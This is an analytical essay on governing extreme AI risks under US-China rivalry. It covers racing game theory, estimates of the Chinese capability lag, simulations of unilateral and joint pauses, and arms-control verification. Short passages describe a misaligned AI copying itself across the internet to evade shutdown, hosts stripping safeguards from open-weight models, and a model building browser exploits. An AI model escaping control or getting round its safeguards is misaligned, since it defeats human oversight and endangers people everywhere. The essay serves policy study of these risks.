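# Governing Extreme AI Risks Under US-China Rivalry

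## Why rivalry makes extreme AI risks hard to govern

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence are in the United States and China. Each government sees AI as a source of economic and military power, each distrusts the other, and no higher authority could make both hold back. The rivalry matters for safety because some harms AI might cause are large enough to reach every country, whoever built the system.

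*Frontier AI* means the most capable models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. That work requires *compute*, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Engineers measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers carry out. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Anyone can download and run it, and its developer cannot recall it afterwards. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most mental work, and *superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of it.

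### Three kinds of extreme risk

The extreme downsides at issue are outcomes on the scale of mass death, great-power war or permanent loss of human control over AI.

The most familiar route is misuse, in which a person or group uses a capable model to do something like design a pathogen or break into a power grid. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. This is far from mass death, but it shows how cheaply a downloadable model can do skilled offensive work. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), points out in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that whoever hosts an open-weight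 model can get round its safeguards, so safety training offers limited protection against misuse. A model released in one country can therefore help an attacker in another country harm people in a third.

AI could lead to war between great powers even if no terrorist misuses it and no AI system goes rogue. A government that believes AI will soon let a rival find its submarines or shoot down its missiles might decide to strike while its nuclear deterrent still works. Countries with no AI industry would also suffer the consequences.

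Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want rather than writing its goals directly, and they cannot reliably tell which goals produced that behaviour. *Alignment* is the problem of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals might copy itself across the internet, and switching it off in its home country would then not stop it. How likely this is remains disputed. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks (cited in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).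 The figure reflects expert opinion, because there are no past cases to count.

Recognising the danger is only part of the difficulty, because governments already share much of this worry. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece reprinted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four dangers that recur in official documents across rival political systems: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also reports that South Korean and Chinese frameworks use roughly 10²⁶ FLOP to identify models that deserve extra scrutiny.

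### The security dilemma

Safety work takes time, money and skilled people. A country that delays a model for three months of testing bears the whole burden of the delay, while everyone, including its rival, benefits from avoiding a global disaster. If it also fears the rival will pull ahead in those three months, it has a reason to test less.

Scholars of international relations call the wider pattern a *security dilemma*. One state acts to make itself safer, which makes its rival less safe. The rival responds in kind, and both end up worse off even though neither wanted a fight. Suppose, for example, that each country can either hold back on dangerous AI work or race. In the invented numbers below, higher is better, and the American result comes first in each pair.

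| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best. But a country that holds back alone gets the worst result, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better only when *p* is above one half. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will still race if each thinks the other will probably race.

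If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other side does, and the example becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*. This matters for policy. With the numbers in the table, good information about the other side could be enough to keep both countries restrained, but in the prisoner's dilemma a country would cheat even if it were sure its rival would hold back. Only a penalty, or a change in what it expects to win, would stop it. Much of the disagreement over racing is in effect about the size of the reward for racing alone. People who think the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world put it high, while those who think a hurried superintelligence would escape its makers put it low, perhaps below zero.

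### The arguments over racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that an American race to superintelligence would carry three dangers.

One is simply being overtaken. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it would be the United States.

Another is triggering a war. Military AI shortens the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and a weaker state might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments can each conclude that they would win. But Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless.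 They think an attack becomes likelier if one side's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they note that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a place where the two countries could fight.

They consider losing control of AGI the gravest danger. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so developers who skip the safety work gain an advantage in a race. A race also leaves less time to solve alignment, makes joint research between the rivals harder, and promotes secrecy, which cuts outsiders off from the debate. Even if most developers are careful, the least careful one may determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from the same premise. Because no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, they argue, each has a reason to share what it learns about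 alignment, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The mechanisms and nuclear history give good reason to expect that a race would crowd out safety work, but the argument does not measure how much.

The paper argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if they were trying to get there first. US conduct is mixed too, since the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But a secret Chinese programme would leave the same public record, and the paper itself cites an October 2025 NBC News story whose headline said China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The paper does seem right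 to warn that if China is not racing, it may start if it becomes convinced that the United States is.

Those who want the United States to stay ahead see the same danger but favor the opposite policy. The best-known argument for this view comes from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay Rendall and colleagues quote at length. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", Aschenbrenner wrote, because a country well in front can "cash in" part of its lead and spend the time on alignment, while one that is neck and neck with a rival cannot. Washington could then use its lead to oversee an international safety regime. This view reflects a fear that whoever controls superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. Others quoted in the paper put more stress on winning. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the political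 scientist Graham Allison holds that "the United States can compete—and win". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to do nothing while it loses, and the American government to use its lead for safety. They doubt the current government would do so. An American monopoly might also help a would-be dictator at home. These objections are serious, but they do not refute the central point that a country with a lead can slow down more easily. One can try to measure how large the US lead is.

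### How far behind China is

In 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly three to eight months. The newest figure, at the short end of that range, comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026), which reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had reached the level of an earlier proprietary American model within 93 days. That American model may not have been the best available, so the gap with the best American models may be longer.

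CAISI has published its method in the most detail. CAISI (2026) borrows it from school testing, where examiners estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together from a table of right and wrong answers. Here the pupils are AI models. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

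CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 sets of test tasks, or *benchmarks*, covering cyber skills, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. On its scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. CAISI then compared the release dates of Chinese and American models of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. By the same approach, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a model from December 2025, a lag of six months.

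How far V4 Pro appears to lag depends a good deal on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it looked only about two months behind. It scored 90% on a public set of hard science questions, compared with 96% for the leading American model. But on a software test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for the American model. A developer can choose which results to publish, and models may have seen public questions in training. CAISI is part of the US government, so its figures also warrant some caution, though it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results.

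Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows how uneven the gap between Chinese and American models can be. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that the model had beaten the top American systems at designing web pages and similar coding. The Decoder, a technology news site, added that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a research-level mathematics test, where some American models came close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Kimi K3* noted that a preliminary overall score put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which suggests that China kept its pace rather than speeding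 up.

Performance gaps expressed as percentages are much less informative than estimates of the lag in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that the US-China performance gap had shrunk to 2.7%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, "the lowest on record". Neither figure can be converted into time, because when leading models all score above 95% on a test, a difference of two points may represent half a year of progress.

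The gap also changes sharply with each release. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed that model at 55 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model and ahead of several others. By December, EconoTimes reported that it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. If the firm kept its scale unchanged, the model went from near parity to a clear deficit in six weeks. The gap is steadier over a longer period. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

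These comparisons cover only released models, and a laboratory on either side may have a stronger one in house. Taken at face value, they put the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use at well under a year. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, estimate that an American pause on its own would gain around six months. The United States has a much wider advantage in compute, with 72% of the world's total since 2022 compared with about 10% for China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

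### Two questions, and what could answer them

If neither country can make itself safe alone, the two rivals may need to build institutions together. Proposals range from an emergency telephone line to a treaty that puts inspectors in data centres, and any of them would have to work between governments that expect each other to cheat.

If they build nothing, a government still has some means of binding developers abroad to its own rules. It can set conditions for selling in its market or withhold chips that foreign developers need, and other states may copy its laws. But a company that needs neither the market nor the chips can ignore these measures, and an open-weight model keeps circulating regardless of the law.

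Nobody has governed superintelligence, so the evidence on both questions is indirect. Formal models, which are more complex versions of the small table above, can show which assumptions lead to restraint and which to a race, but not which assumptions are true. History can show what hostile governments have accepted, from arms limits to inspections, but it is unclear how closely AI resembles a missile, which satellites can detect and inspectors can count. A draft treaty shows that it is possible to write coherent rules, and engineering studies test whether an inspector could catch a breach, but a government might still refuse to sign.

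Laws and export controls already in force provide firmer evidence because researchers can observe how companies respond. But a company may change course for several reasons at once, which makes the effect of any one rule hard to isolate, and most of these rules cover ordinary business rather than catastrophic risks. Public records show the powers of national oversight bodies and what governments have promised in diplomatic agreements, but not how governments would act if keeping a promise went against their interests. Surveys and crisis exercises come closest to showing this because they ask people to choose under pressure, but participants know the crisis is not real.

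## Formal models of one country holding back

The payoff table above gives each country two choices, to hold back or to race, but real developers choose how much safety work to do. How much they can do without falling behind depends on how close their rivals are. The older formal models address how much safety rivals give up to win. A newer one addresses how long a country in front could slow down before the other passes it, and how the risk would change in the meantime.

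### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

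A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own. For two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with μ = 2, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. When both capabilities are known, the leading team chooses a safety level of only Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, so it takes more risk when its rival is close. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk when it is weak, but it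 then wins only if the other team is weak too, which happens less often than a close race.

When enmity is lower, openness can reduce the risk. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only about itself and 42% when both know everything. The warning about openness therefore applies to bitter rivals, not to every race. It may well apply to the United States and China, since each can see roughly where the other stands from published test results, and the gap is small.

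The model also assumes that the best score always wins, although research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. In their version, which has two states, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time at *m* = 6 and 88% of the time at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the older one.

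Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is safer than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. When luck matters a lot, two evenly matched states that can see each other gain little from cutting corners, so both become careful. A state that cannot see its rival and fears it is behind may still cut corners.

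The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories "turning out missiles like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have calmed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik sped up the American satellite programme by showing Washington that the contest was close. The cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and nobody knows the value of *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. If they are right, sharing information about capabilities would reduce risk early in a race and increase it near the end.

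If the loser's tests can also cause disasters, each state in the model cuts safety further, because its own caution protects it less. A country that holds back faces this problem, since its rival's accidents can still harm it.

### A model with a calendar

These models have no dates, so they cannot show how long a pause could last. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds dates in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The paper is mainly about agreements to pause, but it first works out what happens to a country that slows down alone.

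The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that can take over the engineering work of building AI, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts in every scientific field. Capability, *F*, goes from 0 to 1 over this period. The country ahead is the *leader* and the other is the *follower*.

Compute doubles every six months whatever anyone decides. At full speed the leader spends half of it on capability research, 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Its capability grows at the rate

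dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where *K* is total compute, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) measures how much AI helps with the research. That help grows tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the speed. Even so, progress accelerates sharply. The whole period takes 18 months, of which the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 and the second half about three.

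Danger enters as a *hazard*, the chance per month of a catastrophic failure or loss of control, given that none has happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the hazard from running a model of capability *F*, and it builds up with every month of use. The second is the hazard from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability increases. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a year of it leaves about 36%.

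Slowing down therefore exposes the country to each model for more months, but the country knows more about safety when it reaches the next one. Full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the timing of the delay matters because three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), gives a hazard of 0.0047 a month at the start and 1.20 at the end. A month at that final rate would bring catastrophe about 70% of the time.

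The follower's capability, *B*, grows in two ways:

dB/dt = a × 2^(t/12) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − B).

The first part is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. The number *a* is the starting speed of this research, and *t* is the time in months. The second part is *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader through publication, copying, hiring or theft. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower catches up.

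### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

Gan sets *a* and δ so that the follower starts six months behind, initially keeps pace with the leader, and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. This *catch-up time* is twice the lag. These conditions require diffusion to close 10.6% of the gap each month and to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress.

The reason is that a follower that copies has less to copy as it gets closer. Suppose its own research runs at a constant speed *a* and the leader halts with a gap of *G*. The catch-up time is then

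T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a.

Here *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. The lag is G/(a + δG), because until then the follower was covering ground at its full speed. Dividing one by the other gives

T / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

For a follower that copies nothing, the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind takes six months to catch up. At *u* = 3.9, the ratio is 2. The follower then starts at nearly five times the speed of its own research, slows to about three times by the time it has closed half the gap, and covers the last stretch on its own research alone.

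The 81% is inferred from two judgements rather than measured. Both come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Under the simplified formula, a four-month lead would imply a diffusion share of 94%, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

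A year may be an overestimate. Gan's calibration sets the follower's own research equal to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would achieve. The figures from Bogaart and colleagues cited earlier put China's total compute at about a seventh of America's. If that ratio held for frontier research, the model's square-root rule would give the follower about 37% of the leader's research pace instead of 13%. Gan's results for more evenly matched countries then suggest a catch-up time of around eight months. National totals are a rough guide to how much compute each side uses for its best models, but the gap between 1.7% and a seventh is large.

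The leader can also slow down without stopping. The follower never overtakes it as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibration, keeping that pace takes only 0.86% of the leader's compute. If the leader instead devotes 0.5% to capability research and 25% to safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Even if the leader stays ahead, a smaller lead leaves it with fewer options, because the follower can close a narrower gap sooner.

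### Rules for one country while the other races

A government could slow its own industry in several ways. A *risk ceiling* caps the monthly hazard, and a developer that reaches the cap must slow down and move the spare compute into safety. An *R&D-model lag* lets developers use only models above a certain age to help build new ones. A *compute floor* reserves minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, leaving the rest for capability research. The AI Futures Project has proposed versions of all three.

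If the follower did not exist, the ceiling would lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag would lower it to 68%. But when the follower races, both raise the chance of a catastrophe starting in either country. That chance is 80% if the leader also races, 97% under the ceiling, and 87% under the lag.

| What the leader does | Global risk | Starts with leader | Starts with follower | Global risk if both countries' danger runs to the end |
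|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| R&D-model lag | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Compute floor: 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Moves compute from customers to safety, no slowdown | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

*Gan's simulations. The two middle columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.*

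Timing explains the bad results. In the companion paper, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for all the leading companies combined. Full-speed development does not reach it until month 13, so the rule changes nothing for the first year. After that, the leader has to develop very slowly, just when its models are most capable. The lag also puts most of its delay near the end, because using an old model makes little difference while progress is slow and a large difference once it is fast.

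The follower keeps advancing after the leader has nearly stopped. By copying from the highly capable leader, it can nearly catch up at the top of the capability scale. Its hazard has no ceiling, and Gan assumes it builds safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. The world then spends months with two very dangerous programmes instead of one. In a full-speed race, by contrast, the leader finishes while the follower is still well behind.

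The compute floor slows the leader throughout the period, starting in the first month, when waiting adds little danger. It also raises safety research from 5% of compute to 25%, which makes safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast. The extra safety work accounts for much of the benefit. With safety kept at 5%, the best constant research share Gan finds gives a global risk of 57%, compared with 41% under the floor. More delay does not always help, though. A floor that leaves only 0.85% of compute for capability research raises the risk to 67%, nearly all of it from the follower.

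A 12-month pause has the lowest risk in the table, but it uses up the whole lead. The follower catches up just as the pause ends, so a small error in the estimated catch-up time could put the leader behind. The low risk also depends on the freed compute going to safety. If it all goes to customers, the follower overtakes the leader and the risk is 71%.

The AI Futures Project argues for slowing down late instead. A fixed compute floor, it objects, gains most of its time at low capability, but the world needs extra time most at high capability, when mistakes are worse and AI systems can help with the safety work. It also expects American restraint to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Gan's equation already includes this second effect, since diffusion shrinks with the gap, and a late slowdown still performs badly. The first argument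 is harder to dismiss, because Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout, and the companion paper finds that late delay is worthwhile when stronger models make that research more productive. The AI Futures Project concedes that spending more time at lower capability may be better if models are easy to steal or copy.

The last column of the table casts more doubt on the claim that domestic rules backfire. Gan's main results assume that all danger ends in both countries once either completes the takeoff period, perhaps because the winner can use its AI to stop the other's from doing harm. That assumption favours finishing quickly. If each country's danger instead lasts until its own programme is complete, the global risk is 99% in a race, 99% under the ceiling and 97% under the lag. The ceiling and the lag then barely reduce the risk, but they do not increase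 it. The pause also loses most of its advantage, and the floor with 0.85% research, which did badly under the main assumption, has the lowest risk of the rules Gan compares, at 67%.

### Slowing the follower

The leader can also try to make its lead last longer. Gan compares two ways of doing this, each combined with the longest pause that keeps the leader in front.

Gan models restrictions on hardware as halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, so that it doubles every two years instead of every year. This extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3 and lowers the global risk from 29% to 24%. Gan models better protection of research secrets as halving diffusion, which extends the catch-up time to 14.9 months and lowers the risk to 18%.

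Secrecy is not necessarily worth more than hardware controls. A cut in the growth of the chip supply doesn't change the follower's present speed and has only about a year to take effect. When Gan cuts each of the two sources of progress by 10%, either cut adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. The model also leaves out what either policy would cost and whether a government could achieve it. Halving the flow of ideas between two countries with many published papers and downloadable models might be much harder than halving the growth of a chip supply.

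Secrecy could also do harm if it kept safety methods from the follower. Gan tests this for the case where both countries complete their programmes, using a compute floor with 7.7% for capability research. The global risk is 90% if the follower learns about safety only from its own slower work, and 35% if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. This supports Rendall and colleagues' suggestion that rivals share what they learn about alignment. A leader would like to keep its capability research secret and share its safety research, but the AI Futures Project expects most research to combine the two.

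### What the numbers rest on

The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, which offered the first two as a worked example. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's delay at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is the AI Futures Project's guess at what good regulation could achieve. The rate of compute growth, the square root in the research equation, the concentration of danger in the last months and the follower's weaker safety work are Gan's own assumptions.

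Many experts would start from a much lower risk. The companion paper cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, and a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Lower starting figures would shrink all the percentages in the table. The argument about timing depends more on how the danger rises than on how large it is. If it rose gradually instead of jumping at the end, a late slowdown would keep both countries at a less dangerous level, and the ceiling would look better.

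A slower takeoff makes unilateral restraint less effective. When takeoff lasts 36 months, the race carries a risk of 87%, and the leader's best unilateral pause reduces this to 49%, compared with 29% in the main case. The best time to start that pause also shifts from the first day to about month 15.

In the companion paper, Gan tries ten versions of how safety research might work, this time for the leader's frontier alone. Compute floors lower the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. Depending on the version, the ceiling can raise the risk by as much as 24 points or cut it by as much as 74, while the lag can add up to 12 points or remove up to 36. The case for early delay with a lot of safety work is therefore more robust than any single percentage, although it still depends on Gan's basic equations.

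These simulations also assume that the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, whereas the states in the two older models respond to each other. The AI Futures Project thinks China might copy American restraint because it wants safe development too. If it did, the 97% and 87% figures would no longer apply.

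## Formal models of agreement and deterrence between rivals

In Gan's calibration, a country that pauses alone has 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If both pause, neither falls behind, so the pause can last longer. Gan finds that a joint pause of 36 months, with safety research continuing, would lower the global risk from 80% to 2.3%, assuming all danger ends once one country completes the takeoff period. But each government would have to be confident that the other had stopped, and hostile states have rarely had that confidence even about weapons that are easy to count.

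### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Two states that arm for ten years and end up evenly matched could have saved the money by agreeing to stay evenly matched. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states fail to make such agreements because inspectors may learn too much. A visit that confirms a military base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other would cheat in secret, which Coe and Vaynman find incomplete because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in.

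Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring exposes the attempt with probability τ. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the state that might arm will keep to a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × V ≥ λG − k.

*V* is the value a deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arms and conflict. The watching state can offer up to that much as a reward, and withdraw it if it discovers cheating. *G* is how much better off a cheating state would be with the new weapons than under punishment. Better monitoring raises the left side, so every deal needs a minimum level of monitoring, below which a state is better off cheating.

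There is also a maximum, beyond which inspections reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by attacking, or by arming to exploit the weaknesses it has found, than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal can work, even though both states would be better off with one. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the states could accept full inspections and respond to secret arming as fast as to open arming.

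Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure the programmes were over, the United States needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also guarded Saddam's life, and the CIA, which was helping the regime's opponents, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq blocked the inspectors largely to protect Saddam, and senior American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons.

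In the 1980s, by contrast, better-designed inspections rescued a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor at the gate could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases, so the evidence shows that the trade-off can prevent a deal, but not how often it is the deciding factor.

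Vaynman has since applied the idea to AI with Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses often look identical and run through the whole economy, so an inspector would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. The cartel might ease military rivalry, but it would do little about loss of control, since a civilian laboratory could also build an uncontrollable system.

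A pause on frontier AI would be harder to verify than some arms control agreements and easier than others. Large data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide. But inspectors would also need to know what the chips inside are computing, and checking this could expose a company's most valuable secrets.

### What a joint pause is worth

Gan's agreement game also has a minimum and a maximum level of monitoring, but here cost sets the maximum. At a public review date, the leader proposes how much monitoring each country will pay for, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, each country then either pauses or secretly advances.

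Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for full control of what follows, and assumes the two would split control equally if both paused or both developed AI. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value. The chance of one is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
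|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5.

Monitoring changes the odds of a *breakout*, a secret or open advance by a country that had agreed to hold back. Suppose inspectors make *m* findings a month on average while someone is cheating, and the other country has a *response window* of *w* months in which a finding still helps. The chance that a cheat escapes for that long is e^(−mw). If the inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. That threat is believable, because restarting is worth 1.0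 to the country that makes it and waiting is worth only 0.6. A breakout is therefore worth 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) on average, and it stops being attractive when this falls to 2.5. That requires

mw ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383.

The number 0.383 measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. At the start of the pause, the window is the 12 months the follower needs to catch up, so deterrence requires 0.383 / 12 = 0.032 findings a month.

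Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Neither would give up more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so each would accept at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. At the start, deterrence lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still above the 1.0 from a race.

Such light monitoring would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. It deters because a breakout is then no better than cooperation on average, but a government that tried anyway would still succeed in 68% of cases. Cutting that chance to 10% would cost 5.2 under Gan's formula, twice what the pause is worth before subtracting the cost of monitoring. Even with the most monitoring both countries would pay for, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time, and few defence ministries would consider such a pause verified.

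### Why time runs out

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. At the rate of growth Gan assumes, a secret programme that began in month 24 could do its own research four times as fast as one that began on the first day. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two. Comparing the two countries' models would not reveal this increase in danger, because the gap between them stays the same.

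A shorter window requires more findings a month to deter a breakout. At month 18 the window is 7.10 months, so deterrence takes 0.383 / 7.10 = 0.0539 findings a month. This reduces the value of cooperation by 27 × 0.0539 = 1.46, leaving 2.5 − 1.46 = 1.04, barely more than the 1.0 from a race. At month 24 the window is 5.74 months, the required rate is 0.0667 and the reduction is 1.80. Inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race because cooperation would be worth only 0.70.

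The two limits are equal at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. The other dates come from changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
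| A country needs two months to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

*Gan's results for a planned pause of 36 months.*

If monitoring cost half as much, the game would stop applying at month 31.8, because after that the pause would end on schedule before a breakout could succeed.

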